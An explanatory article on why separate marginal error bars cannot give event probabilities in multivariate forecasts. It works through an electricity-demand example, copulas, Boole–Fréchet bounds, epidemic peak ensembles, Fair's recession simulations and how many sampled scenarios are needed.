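# Why separate error bars fail for multivariate time-series forecasts, and how sampled joint scenarios give the probability of events

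## What an error bar on each variable leaves out

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible values of a future quantity, while a point forecast gives one best guess. Weather services, grid operators, retailers and public health agencies use probabilistic forecasts, usually to predict many values at once. For example, a utility needs to forecast electricity demand in every region it serves for each of the coming days. This is a multivariate time-series forecast, and the number of future steps it covers is its forecast horizon.

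Forecasters usually show uncertainty with error bars. For each variable at each future step, they mark a range around the central prediction that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. Plotted over time, the ranges merge into a shaded band. Each range is a marginal interval, meaning it comes from a marginal distribution, or marginal, which is the forecast distribution of one variable at one step, considered alone.

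Separate error bars are enough for many decisions. A post on the forecasting blog Minimize Regret, *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead*, gives the example of a hotel deciding whether to buy more beach chairs for today's guests. Another question in the post is how likely it is that tomorrow and the day after will both be hot, which a separate error bar for each day can't answer. This is an event query, a question about the probability of an event that involves the future as a whole. Other event queries concern a weekly total passing a limit, the height of a peak, or two shortages at once. To answer one, a forecaster needs the joint distribution, which is the probability distribution of all variables at all future steps together. It contains every marginal and also the dependence, meaning how the outcomes of different variables and steps are related.

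Much forecasting software produces only marginals. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed time-series foundation models, which are pretrained on many series and forecast new ones without retraining, and found that two-thirds produced only single best guesses or a separate distribution for each step. Several prominent models of 2026 forecast quantiles, the values that each variable will exceed at each step with given probabilities. In the experiments of *PathFM* (2026), a paper on a model that generates complete futures directly, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0 all needed an added procedure to turn their quantiles into complete futures.

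### Fourteen intervals for one week

Suppose a utility forecasts daily demand in two regions, north and south, for the next seven days, giving fourteen quantities, and knows the marginal distribution of each one exactly. Every forecast error, meaning actual demand minus forecast demand, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A normal variable lands more than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 10% of the time, and more than 1.28 below it another 10%. So each 80% marginal interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.28, and over many weeks each of the fourteen intervals contains the actual demand 80% of the time.

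The utility has bought enough fuel to meet the total forecast demand plus 14 units, one spare unit per region per day. It wants to know the probability that total demand over both regions and all seven days exceeds the forecast by more than 14 units.

The answer depends on whether the errors are correlated, and there is good reason to expect that they are. If a heatwave turns out hotter than forecast, people in both regions use more air conditioning until the heat breaks, so demand exceeds its forecast in both regions on Monday and again on Tuesday. Errors can also cancel. If a factory moves a production run from the northern region to the southern one, both regional forecasts miss, but total demand stays the same.

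A scenario is one complete simulated future drawn at random from the joint forecast distribution. Here it is a list of fourteen demands. The seven northern values form a path, the part of a scenario that follows one variable through time. Planners use the word "scenario" differently. *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* (Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes the planner's scenario as a projection that holds only under stated conditions, such as an autumn booster campaign for everyone over 60, with no probability attached to those conditions. A statistical scenario is a random draw that isn't built around such conditions, and a forecaster with many draws can estimate the probability of an event from the share of draws in which it happens. For normal errors and a simple total, though, a formula gives the probability without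 sampling.

### Four answers from the same intervals

If the fourteen errors are jointly normal, their sum S is normal too. Its mean is 0, so its variance settles the question. Each error has variance 1, so the covariance of errors i and j equals their correlation ρᵢⱼ, and

Var(S) = 14 + 2 × (the sum of ρᵢⱼ over all 91 pairs of errors).

If the errors are independent, every correlation is 0 and the variance of the total error is 14. The standard deviation is √14 = 3.74, so a total error of 14 is 3.74 standard deviations from zero. The probability of exceeding it is 0.009%, or about one week in 11,000.

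Now let the errors within a region persist, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring days, 0.8² = 0.64 two days apart, and in general 0.8 to the power of the lag. A week has six pairs of days at lag one, five at lag two and so on, so one region contributes

7 + 2 × (6×0.8 + 5×0.8² + 4×0.8³ + 3×0.8⁴ + 2×0.8⁵ + 0.8⁶) = 7 + 2 × 12.19 = 31.39.

If the two regions are uncorrelated, the variance is twice that, 62.78, and the standard deviation is 7.92. The limit of 14 is then only 1.77 standard deviations from the mean, and the probability rises to 3.9%.

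If the two regions' errors also have a correlation of 0.5 on the same day, fading with the lag in the same way, then Monday's northern error and Wednesday's southern error have correlation 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. The pairs that cross regions add another 31.39 to the variance, which becomes 94.17, and the probability is 7.5%. If all fourteen errors are equal in every week, all the correlations are 1 and the variance is 14² = 196. The limit is then exactly one standard deviation out, and the probability is 15.9%, or about one week in six.

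| How the errors go together | Variance of the total | 80% range for the total error | Probability that the total exceeds the forecast by 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 14 | ±4.8 | 0.009% |
| Persistent within each region | 62.8 | ±10.2 | 3.9% |
| Persistent, and correlated between regions | 94.2 | ±12.4 | 7.5% |
| All equal | 196 | ±17.9 | 15.9% |

The utility's chart shows the same fourteen correct intervals in all four rows, but the probabilities differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

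The third column is relevant to a common shortcut, which is to get an 80% range for the weekly total by adding up the fourteen upper ends and the fourteen lower ends. This gives ±17.9, which is right only when all the errors move together and is almost four times too wide when they are independent. According to Minimize Regret, the sum of quantiles is not the quantile of the sum. The expected total, however, is the sum of the expected values under any dependence, which may be why the shortcut feels safe.

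The table does not cover every possibility. If every southern error is the exact negative of the northern error on the same day, the total error is always 0 and the probability of passing 14 is 0. The probability can also be higher than 15.9%. Suppose the northern error takes one value X all week and the southern error one value Y, so that the total passes 14 when X + Y exceeds 2. Suppose also that the top 31.7% of X values and the top 31.7% of Y values fall in the same weeks, but that within those weeks the largest X is paired with the smallest Y, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on. In the middle of this arrangement, X and Y are both 1. Every other pair has a larger sum, because the quantiles of a normal distribution spread out faster and faster towards the tail. The total error therefore passes 14 in 31.7% of weeks. Nobody expects electricity demand to behave like this,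 but the fourteen intervals don't rule it out.

### Sklar's theorem and the proof that marginals are not enough

Normal errors simplify the arithmetic, but the gap can also arise with other error distributions. The general result rests on Sklar's theorem.

Write F₁(y) for the probability that the first quantity is at most y, F₂(y) for the same probability for the second quantity, and so on. Feeding an outcome into its own function turns it into a percentile between 0 and 1, and if the marginal is continuous, that percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. A copula is a joint distribution function for several variables, each of them uniform between 0 and 1. In other words, it is a joint distribution of percentiles. Sklar's theorem, in the modern form that Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, sets out, has two parts. For any joint distribution function F with marginals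 F₁ to Fₙ there is a copula C such that

F(y₁, …, yₙ) = C(F₁(y₁), …, Fₙ(yₙ)),

and C is unique if all the marginals are continuous. Conversely, any copula at all, put together with any marginals at all, gives a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals.

The converse is a problem for error bars because it lets the forecaster choose any copula without changing any of the intervals. Perez-Diaz and colleagues use it to prove that, for any continuous marginals over a horizon of two or more steps, at least two joint distributions share those marginals but give different probabilities to some event that spans several steps. Their proof compares the two extreme ways a pair of quantities can depend on each other, which can be illustrated with a single random number.

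Let U be uniform between 0 and 1. In the first construction, both quantities are at percentile U of their own marginals, so Y₁ = F₁⁻¹(U) and Y₂ = F₂⁻¹(U). In the second, Y₁ is the same, but Y₂ is at the opposite percentile, so Y₂ = F₂⁻¹(1 − U). Since 1 − U is also uniform between 0 and 1, Y₂ has the marginal F₂ in both constructions, and a chart of marginal intervals looks the same for both. But the probability that both quantities exceed their medians differs, as the proposition states. It is 50% in the first construction, where this happens whenever U is above one half, and 0 in the second, because U and 1 − U can't both be above one half.

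Choosing between the two constructions with a biased coin toss before each draw leaves the marginals unchanged. Varying the bias gives the event any probability between 0 and 50%, so infinitely many joint distributions have the same marginals. If the forecast has fourteen quantities instead of two, and the other twelve are drawn independently from their marginals, the event about the first two still has a different probability under each construction.

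The first construction uses the comonotonic copula, C(u₁, u₂) = min(u₁, u₂), and the second uses the countermonotonic copula, C(u₁, u₂) = max(u₁ + u₂ − 1, 0). Independence, C(u₁, u₂) = u₁u₂, lies between them and gives the event a probability of 25%. It is only one of infinitely many possible copulas, so a forecaster who multiplies marginal probabilities has chosen a dependence just as much as one who estimates correlations.

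Marginals alone determine the probability of any event that concerns one variable at one step, as well as the expected total and the expected number of days above a limit. The probability of an event that involves several quantities also depends on how those quantities vary together. More data, sharper ranges and better calibration of the marginals cannot supply that information, so it has to come from somewhere else, such as past errors or a model of the whole future. Perez-Diaz and colleagues accordingly treat an assumption as necessary for converting marginals to scenarios, but not for converting scenarios to marginals. Forecasters who make that assumption usually choose a copula, fit it to past data and sample from it.

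Geenens warns that when data are not continuous, such as the number of spare parts sold in a day or rainfall with many dry days, several copulas fit the same joint distribution. The marginals and the dependence can then no longer be cleanly separated, and measures of dependence computed from the copula shift with the marginals. Separate error bars still leave out how the variables depend on each other. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads is 50% if they always match and 0 if they never do, although each coin's marginal is the same in both cases.

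### What the marginals do pin down

Marginals place limits on the probability of an event, sometimes tight enough to use. The mathematicians George Boole and Maurice Fréchet derived these limits for the two simplest combinations of events. Let n events have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and assume nothing about how they depend on each other.

If event i has probability pᵢ, the probability that all the events happen is at least max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and at most the smallest pᵢ. The upper limit holds because all the events happening together cannot be likelier than the least likely event alone. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one event fails to happen is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, Σ(1 − pᵢ).

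If each event i has probability pᵢ, the probability that at least one of the events happens is at least the largest pᵢ and at most min(1, Σpᵢ).

These bounds are sharp, meaning some joint distribution reaches each one, so tightening them requires information about dependence. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) proves the sharp bounds for the wider family of events "at least k out of n happen" by building the extreme distributions piece by piece. When all n events have the same probability p and k is smaller than n, the upper bound simplifies to min(1, np/k).

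In the electricity example, suppose each of the fourteen events is demand exceeding the upper end of its 80% interval, which has a probability of 10%. The bounds then put the probability that all fourteen happen in the same week between 0 and 10%, and the probability that at least one happens between 10% and 100%. The probability that seven or more happen is between 0 and 20%, and the probability that all fourteen intervals contain the actual demand is between 0 and 80%.

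A range of 0 to 80% is little use to a planner. Such bounds are more useful when there are few events and their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If two pumps each fail with probability 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure is between 0.1% and 0.2%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The bounds widen as the horizon and the number of variables grow, because each added step or variable adds its own probability to the upper bound.

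### Which way the error goes

Many calculations assume independence by default because the probabilities can then simply be multiplied. The result can be too high or too low, so a cautious user doesn't know which way to correct it. The table compares independence with the case in which all errors move together.

| Event in the coming week | Errors independent | All errors equal | Range the marginals permit |
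|---|---|---|---|
| All fourteen demands pass their 10% upper limits | about 1 in 100 trillion | 10% | 0 to 10% |
| At least seven pass | 0.02% | 10% | 0 to 20% |
| At least one passes | 77% | 10% | 10% to 100% |
| All fourteen 80% intervals hold | 4.4% | 80% | 0 to 80% |

Assuming independence greatly understates the probability of the first two events and overstates that of the third. Under independence, the chance of no breach is 0.9^14, or 23%, so the chance of at least one is 77%, compared with 10% when everything moves together.

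If a week has fourteen limits, each with a 10% chance of being breached, it will have 1.4 breaches on average, whatever the dependence between the errors. When the errors are independent, most weeks have one or two breaches. When all the errors are equal, one week in ten has fourteen breaches and the rest have none. Positive dependence therefore concentrates the same average number of breaches in fewer weeks. A utility that pays a fixed penalty for any week with a breach would overestimate its risk by assuming independence. The same assumption would lead a utility that can cope with two breaches in a week, but not ten, to greatly underestimate its risk.

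Dependence also makes breaches cluster on a smaller scale. The chance that north and south both pass their upper limits on a given day is 1% if the regions are independent, 3.2% with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, and 10% if they move together. For the northern region alone, the chance of getting through all seven days without a breach is 48% if the daily errors are independent and 90% if they are equal. The 48% is the product of the daily probabilities of staying under the limit. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that this calculation ignores the earlier values in the series. When high values tend to follow high values, it underestimates how long a spell under the limit lasts.

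Treating positively correlated errors as independent overstates the probability of sudden changes. For example, if the northern error rises by more than 2 units from Monday to Tuesday, the grid operator has to meet an unforeseen jump at short notice. If the two days' errors are independent, their difference has variance 2, and the probability of such a rise is 7.9%. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4 and the probability to 0.08%. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk in the weekly total and overstates the risk of a daily jump, so no single safety margin corrects both.

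The last row of the table shows that, with independent errors, all fourteen values stay inside their 80% ranges in only 4.4% of weeks. People who see an 80% ribbon on a chart tend to expect the whole line of actual demand to stay inside it four times out of five. Stronger dependence raises the 4.4% towards 80%, but only complete dependence brings it all the way there. Statisticians can widen the ranges into a simultaneous band, which contains the whole path with a stated probability, but this doesn't show how uncertain the weekly total is.

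### Peaks that a daily band hides

Epidemiologists ran into the problem in 2020, when governments were using simulated COVID-19 curves to plan hospital capacity. A modeller typically ran a simulation many times with different plausible parameters to produce an ensemble of epidemic curves. To summarise the ensemble, the modeller computed the median and some percentiles of the curves for each day and joined them into a ribbon. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) showed that this standard method systematically underestimates the height of the peak.

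Suppose a forecast consists of ten simulated outbreaks, each with 100 cases on one day and none on any other, and each peaking on a different day. On any of those ten days, nine curves are at 0 and one is at 100, so the median and the 75th percentile are both 0. The ribbon is therefore flat at 0, although every simulation contains a day with 100 cases. The modeller was unsure about the timing of the peak but quite sure of its height, and the daily percentiles make it look as if there will be no peak.

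Juul and colleagues illustrated this with an invented epidemic in a place called Transmithaca. The daily bands put the peak between 2,000 and 3,000, but every curve in the ensemble climbed above 4,000. A hospital manager who prepared for the top of the band would have been short of beds in every simulated future. Ensembles that modellers produced in Denmark are stronger evidence, because an invented example can be designed to show a large effect. In those ensembles, 67%, 54% and 38% of the peaks lay above the daily 75th percentile, where a reader of the chart would expect about 25%. These figures measure only how much the bands distort an ensemble, which could itself be wrong about the real epidemic.

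Juul and colleagues summarise whole curves instead of separate days, mainly with a curve box plot, which ranks the curves from the most central to the most unusual. A curve counts as central if it often lies between the highest and lowest members of small random groups of the other curves. The plot shades the region covered by the most central half of the curves. The shading therefore includes the peak of each central curve, even if the curves peak on different days. For the ten toy outbreaks, it would fill the chart up to 100. The plot doesn't give a manager with 3,500 beds the probability of needing more. For that, Juul and colleagues recommend counting the curves in the ensemble that pass the limit.

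Readers of the epidemic charts made a slightly different mistake from assuming independence. They took the top edge of the ribbon as a limit on the peak, without multiplying any probabilities. The same reading fails in the electricity example. The upper edge sits 1.28 above the forecast every day, and each error has a 10% chance of exceeding it, but if the errors are independent, the largest of the fourteen exceeds it in 77% of weeks.

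The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub gathered projections from several modelling teams for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Until mid-2022 the teams submitted quantiles for each week, and after that they submitted up to 100 simulated curves each. Sherratt and colleagues studied the July 2022 round, in which five teams projected cases and deaths for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and compared the curves with weekly quantiles computed from them. The agency wanted to know about cumulative totals and the number, size and timing of peaks. The researchers could estimate all of these from the curves, but not in any meaningful way from the weekly quantiles. For example, they found that 10% of the 5,920 simulations ended with a higher total than the preceding year's. That figure pools countries, outcomes and four sets of policy assumptions, so it is not a forecast of what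 would happen.

Sherratt and colleagues found much less difference between the two formats for central estimates, and they accept weekly quantiles for short-term monitoring, where the question is roughly how many cases to expect next week. They also note that quantiles take little storage and allow contributions from models that cannot simulate curves. Their comparison did not settle how many curves a team must submit to represent its model properly. They suggest that quantiles might be the more stable summary when there are few curves.

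## How a set of sampled scenarios gives the probability of an event

To find the probability of an event, a forecaster draws M scenarios from the joint forecast distribution, checks whether the event happens in each one, and reports the fraction in which it does:

estimated probability = (number of scenarios in which the event happens) / M.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an estimate from repeated random draws. The event can be anything a computer can check in one complete scenario. The method requires no formula for the distribution of a total or a peak, and it works the same way whether the scenarios come from a model of the economy, past forecast errors or a generative neural network.

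### One set of scenarios, many questions

Here are ten invented scenarios for the utility's week. Each row lists the forecast errors from Monday to Sunday, so 0.9 means demand turns out 0.9 units above its forecast. The errors persist from day to day and tend to move together across the two regions. A real decision would need far more scenarios, but ten can be counted by hand.

| Scenario | Northern errors, Monday to Sunday | Southern errors, Monday to Sunday | Total |
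|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, −0.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4 | −0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 1.7, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | 16.8 |
| 3 | −1.1, −0.7, −0.9, −1.3, −0.8, −0.4, −0.2 | −0.3, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1 | −7.8 |
| 4 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 | −0.7, −0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 5 | −0.5, −0.8, −0.2, 0.1, −0.3, −0.7, −1.0 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.9 |
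| 6 | 1.6, 1.3, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.4, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | −0.2, −0.6, −1.2, −1.5, −1.1, −1.4, −0.9 | −0.9, −1.3, −0.8, −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, −0.4 | −12.2 |
| 8 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4 | −0.2, −0.5, −1.0, −0.7, −1.2, −0.8, −0.3 | −3.4 |
| 9 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4, 1.9, 1.7 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2 | 9.9 |
| 10 | −0.8, −0.4, −0.1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.1 |

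The upper limit for a single region on a single day is 1.28, the top of its 80% interval.

| Question | Scenarios in which it happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does total demand exceed the forecast by more than 14? | 2 | 10% |
| Does the combined error of both regions pass 2.5 on any day? | 2, 6, 9 | 30% |
| Does the north pass its upper limit during the week? | 2, 4, 6, 9 | 40% |
| Does it do so by Wednesday? | 2, 6 | 20% |
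| Does the north stay above its limit for three days or more? | 2, 9 | 20% |
| Do both regions pass their limits on the same day? | 2, 6 | 20% |
| If the north passes its limit, does the combined error pass 2.5 on any day? | 2, 6, 9, out of 2, 4, 6, 9 | 75% |

For the total, the forecaster adds up the fourteen errors in each scenario and counts the sums above 14. Leaving out the lowest and highest of the ten sums also gives a rough 80% range, from −7.8 to 9.9, while adding up the ends of the fourteen intervals gave ±17.9.

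To estimate the probability of a peak above some limit, the forecaster finds the worst day in each scenario, then counts the scenarios in which that day is over the limit. Suppose the utility can import up to 2.5 extra units of power a day. The combined error exceeds 2.5 from Wednesday to Friday in scenario 2, on Monday in scenario 6 and at the weekend in scenario 9. On any given day, at most one scenario in ten is over the limit, but three in ten go over it at some point. The daily bands for COVID-19 hid peaks for the same reason.

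In maintenance, it can matter when a quantity first crosses a limit. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of a machine whose vibration may pass a safety limit. In the ten scenarios, the north first passes 1.28 on Monday once, on Tuesday once, on Friday twice and not at all in the other six. The probability that it has stayed under the limit is therefore 90% after Monday, 80% after Tuesday and 60% from Friday on. The scenarios don't give an average day of first crossing, because six of them end before any crossing, and averaging the other four would leave out every week in which the north stays under the limit.

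The length of a run matters when damage builds up, as when pollution stays above a legal limit. The forecaster measures the longest run in each scenario. For the north, it is four days in scenario 2, three in scenario 9, two in scenario 6 and one in scenario 4.

To estimate a conditional probability, the forecaster keeps only the scenarios that meet the condition and finds the fraction in which the event happens. The north passes its limit in four of the ten scenarios, and the combined error passes 2.5 in three of those four, so the conditional probability is 75%, compared with 30% overall. This estimate is less precise because it uses four scenarios instead of ten. It also describes which events tend to occur together, which may differ from what an action would cause. For example, heat can raise both electricity prices and demand, so scenarios with high prices may also have high demand,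 but a utility that raised its prices would not expect demand to go up.

All these answers are consistent because they come from the same ten scenarios. A three-day run above the limit cannot be more likely than a single crossing. The 30% for the combined error equals 40% × 75% plus 60% × 0, since no week in which the north stays under its limit has such a day.

Sampled scenarios can give the probability of an event only if each scenario is detailed and long enough to show whether the event happens. They cannot give the probability of an hourly peak if they contain only daily values, or of a ten-day run if they cover only seven days.

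### Recession odds from a simulated economy

Economists estimated probabilities by counting simulated futures decades before neural networks could generate them. In the 1980s, people who modelled national economies usually published a base forecast and a few alternatives, and assigned any probabilities by judgement. Fair (1991), in *Estimating Event Probabilities from Macroeconomic Models Using Stochastic Simulation*, proposed running a model many times with random shocks and counting how often a recession occurred. The published version, Fair (1993), *Estimating Event Probabilities from Macroeconometric Models Using Stochastic Simulation*, gives the example of 1,000 simulated futures of eight quarters each. If 150 contain two consecutive quarters of falling output, the probability of a recession is 15%.

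Fair's model of the US economy had 98 accounting identities and 30 estimated equations with random errors. In each trial, the computer drew a shock for every estimated equation in every quarter, using the variances and covariances of the model's past errors. It then solved the model one quarter at a time, feeding each result into the next. Shocks to different parts of the economy were therefore correlated, and the effects of a bad quarter carried over into the next.

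Fair applied this to the five quarters from the start of 1990 to the first quarter of 1991, with 1,000 trials in each of three versions. The first version drew only the shocks. The second also drew the model's coefficients, because their estimates were uncertain. The third added uncertainty about variables from outside the model, such as government spending and exports.

| Event within the five quarters | Shocks only | Shocks and coefficients | Outside variables added |
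|---|---|---|---|
| At least two consecutive quarters of falling output | 27.5% | 32.1% | 39.3% |
| At least two quarters of falling output, consecutive or not | 42.6% | 48.3% | 52.2% |
| At least two quarters with inflation above 7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4.9% |

Output fell in the last quarter of 1990 and again in the first quarter of 1991, so both recession events happened. Inflation never went above 5.2%. Fair thought the recession probabilities were perhaps lower than one might hope, given the outcome. The simulations also started from the actual values of the outside variables, which nobody knew at the end of 1989, so the probabilities were not quite forecasts. When the model predicted those variables too, the probability of two consecutive falls dropped from 39.3% to 28%, partly because its equations missed a slowdown in government spending.

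Fair also tried treating the errors of the outside variables as uncorrelated. This raised the probability of high inflation from 4.9% to 7.7% but barely changed the recession probabilities. The effect of ignoring correlation therefore depends on the event.

When Fair drew coefficients, he drew them once per trial and kept them for the whole horizon. If the true effect of interest rates on spending is larger than the estimate, it is larger in every quarter, so the errors persist. Drawing new coefficients each quarter would let the errors partly cancel. The economist Gregory Chow objected to drawing coefficients at all, because the true ones are fixed and only the shocks are random. Fair came to agree, and added that the choice made little practical difference. But a forecaster who wants a probability that reflects everything unknown has reason to draw them, and in Fair's table doing so raises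 the probability of each recession event by about five percentage points.

Akram, Binning and Maih (2016), in *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, applied the same counting at Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. Central banks often publish fan charts, which show shaded ranges around a forecast for inflation or growth. They usually build these charts from the marginal distribution of each variable in each quarter. Akram and colleagues drew 200,000 futures of the US economy from mid-2015 to mid-2020, with new parameters and new shocks each time. On a chart built from whole futures, one of these futures stayed inside the most central 10% band throughout. On the ordinary fan chart, the same future crossed all the bands and in some periods left the 68% range, so a reader would have thought it unlikely.

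Neither chart gives the probability of a particular combination of events, so Akram and colleagues counted the sampled futures in which it occurred. In 1,809 of the 200,000 futures, or 0.9%, interest rates stayed below 1% and growth stayed between 0 and 2% from the second quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2017. In 60,581 futures, or 30.3%, interest rates stayed above 1% from the second quarter of 2016 to the first quarter of 2018. They credit the method to a 2002 paper by Garratt and colleagues on the UK economy, although Fair's working paper had described it eleven years earlier.

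Akram and colleagues also show how to adjust a set of scenarios without drawing a new one. Models of this kind often give wider forecasts than practitioners find reasonable. In a method called entropic tilting, the forecaster sets a condition for the forecast, such as a smaller variance for inflation, and the computer finds the scenario weights that meet it while staying as close as possible to equal. The probability of an event is then the sum of the weights of the scenarios in which it happens.

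In the electricity example, suppose a new weather report raises the utility's estimate of the chance that the north passes its limit from 40% to 60%. The four scenarios in which this happens then get a weight of 15% each, and the other six get 6.7% each. The probability that the total passes 14 rises from 10% to 15%, and the probability that the combined error passes 2.5 on some day rises from 30% to 45%. Tilting cannot add new scenarios, so if the north stayed within its limit in all ten, its probability of passing the limit would be zero under any weights.

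### How many scenarios are enough

Two forecasters who draw different scenarios from the same model will get slightly different answers. To measure the difference, give each scenario a score of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event has probability p under the model, the average score is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average squared score is also p, and the variance of the score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The average of M independent scores has a variance M times smaller, so the standard error of the estimated probability is

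√(p(1 − p)/M).

In the version of the electricity example with persistent and correlated errors, the total has a 7.5% probability of passing 14. With 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of the estimated probability is √(0.075 × 0.925/1,000) = 0.0083, or 0.8 percentage points. About two-thirds of sets of 1,000 scenarios will therefore give an estimate between 6.7% and 8.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios.

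For rare events, the error relative to the probability matters more. A standard error of 0.3 percentage points is small if the probability is 30%, but too large to be useful if the probability is 0.1%. Dividing the standard error by p gives a relative error of √((1 − p)/(Mp)). When p is small, this is close to one divided by the square root of the number of scenarios in which the event happens. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 such scenarios, however many must be drawn in total to get them.

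| Probability under the model | Standard error with 1,000 scenarios | Chance that none of 32 scenarios contains the event | Scenarios needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 0.8 points | 8% | about 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 72% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 97% | about 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 points | 99.7% | about 1,000,000 |

The table includes 32 scenarios because *PathFM* uses that many for each forecast in its tests. A set of 100, the most a team could submit to the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, has a 37% chance of containing no scenario in which a 1% event happens. The number a team should submit therefore depends on how rare the events of interest are.

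If the event happens in none of the M scenarios, the forecaster should not report a probability of zero. When M is large, an event with a probability as high as roughly 3/M would still be absent from every scenario 5% of the time. So an event absent from 1,000 scenarios could have a probability of up to 0.3%, and one absent from 32 could have a probability of up to 9%.

Fair's results show this noise. For the same model and the same five quarters, 1,000 trials gave recession probabilities of 32.1% and 48.3%, while 100 trials gave 35% and 51%. The standard error with 100 trials is about 5 points, so gaps of 3 points are unsurprising. Fair wrote that 100 trials still left considerable error and recommended using more. For the two Norges Bank events, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.1 points, assuming independent draws.

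Comparing two options takes fewer scenarios if you test both on the same ones. For a utility choosing between 14 and 16 spare units of fuel, the difference in results then depends only on the weeks in which the total falls between those two amounts. Fair reused the same shocks in all three versions of the simulation so that differences between random draws would not affect the comparison.

### The error that more scenarios do not reduce

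The standard error measures how far a count is likely to be from the model's own probability. The model's probability may itself be wrong, and drawing more scenarios does not help with that. *PathFM* gives the relationship for independent draws. The average squared error, measured against the true probability, is

(model probability − true probability)² + p(1 − p)/M,

where p is again the model's probability. Only the last term shrinks as M grows.

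Suppose the true probability is 7.5% and the model's is 9.5%. The typical error of the estimate is 3.5 percentage points with 100 scenarios, 2.2 with 1,000, and 2.0 with a million. After the first few hundred scenarios, most of the remaining error comes from the model.

The gap can be much larger if the model has the wrong dependence. If the true errors are persistent and correlated between regions, but the model treats all fourteen errors as independent, a million scenarios will contain about 91 in which the total passes 14. The forecaster would report a probability of 0.009% with a relative sampling error of only about 10%, but the true probability would be about 800 times higher.

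Fair checked the economic model against history by estimating recession probabilities for 145 overlapping five-quarter periods between 1954 and 1990. Two consecutive quarters of falling output occurred in 13.8% of the periods, but the model's average probability was 28.5%, even when it used the actual values of the outside variables. That gap is too large to come from chance in the draws. The probabilities were still informative, because the model scored 0.192 on a measure where zero is perfect, while always forecasting the historical frequency scored 0.238. Fair noted that almost all of this test used data to which the model had already been fitted, which would make its results look better.

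*PathFM*'s results for marginal intervals show both kinds of error. Increasing the number of independent paths from 32 to 1,024 raised the share of outcomes inside the 80% intervals by 4 points, with smaller gains as the number grew. But with 512 paths, the larger version's 90% intervals still contained only 86.5% of outcomes.

### Getting the same precision from fewer draws

Drawing 10,000 scenarios is fast for a model with a simple formula, but it can be slow for a large neural network or a climate simulation. Forecasters can reduce the number by spreading the draws more evenly, by concentrating them where the event is likely, or by using a model that attaches a probability to each scenario.

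*PathFM* uses stratified sampling to spread its random draws evenly. The model generates each scenario from random noise, starting with one random number for each variable and time step. If these numbers are drawn independently, 32 draws may include too many high values and too few low ones. Stratified sampling divides the normal distribution into 32 equally likely slices, takes the middle of each, and assigns these values to the 32 scenarios in random order, separately for each variable and step. Across 100 forecasting tasks, 32 stratified scenarios scored almost as well as 256 independent ones.

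That result concerns marginal accuracy, and the gain was smaller for whole paths. On a combined score that covers totals, peaks and first crossings, where higher is better, the larger version of *PathFM* got 0.534 with 32 independent paths, 0.546 with 32 stratified paths and 0.550 with 128 independent paths. The 32 stratified paths therefore did not match 128 independent ones on this score, as one would expect, because the random dealing evens out each variable and step but leaves their combinations to chance. The standard error formula does not apply to the stratified paths, since they are not independent draws. With any sampling method, 32 equally weighted scenarios can only give probabilities in steps of about 3.1%.

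For rare events, a forecaster can shift the draws towards the event and then correct for the shift. In the version of the electricity example where all fourteen errors are independent, the total passes 14 in only 0.009% of weeks, and plain counting needs about 1.1 million scenarios to estimate that probability with a 10% relative error. If the computer adds 1 to every error it draws, the average total becomes 14 and half of the scenarios pass the limit. Each scenario then gets a weight equal to its likelihood under the original model divided by its likelihood under the shifted one. For a scenario with total error S, the weight is e^(7 − S), which is 0.0009 when S is 14 and less when S is larger. Adding up the weights of the scenarios that pass the limit and dividing by the number of all scenarios gives 0.009% on average. This method needs about 420 scenarios for the same precision.

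*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) does this inside a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a realistic sample remains. At each step, the paper's method, DireSMC, nudges each sample towards the event and updates its weight to account for the nudge. When a few samples come to hold most of the weight, DireSMC copies them, drops samples with little weight, and evens out the weights. The probability estimate is right on average however badly the nudges work, though bad nudges make it noisier.

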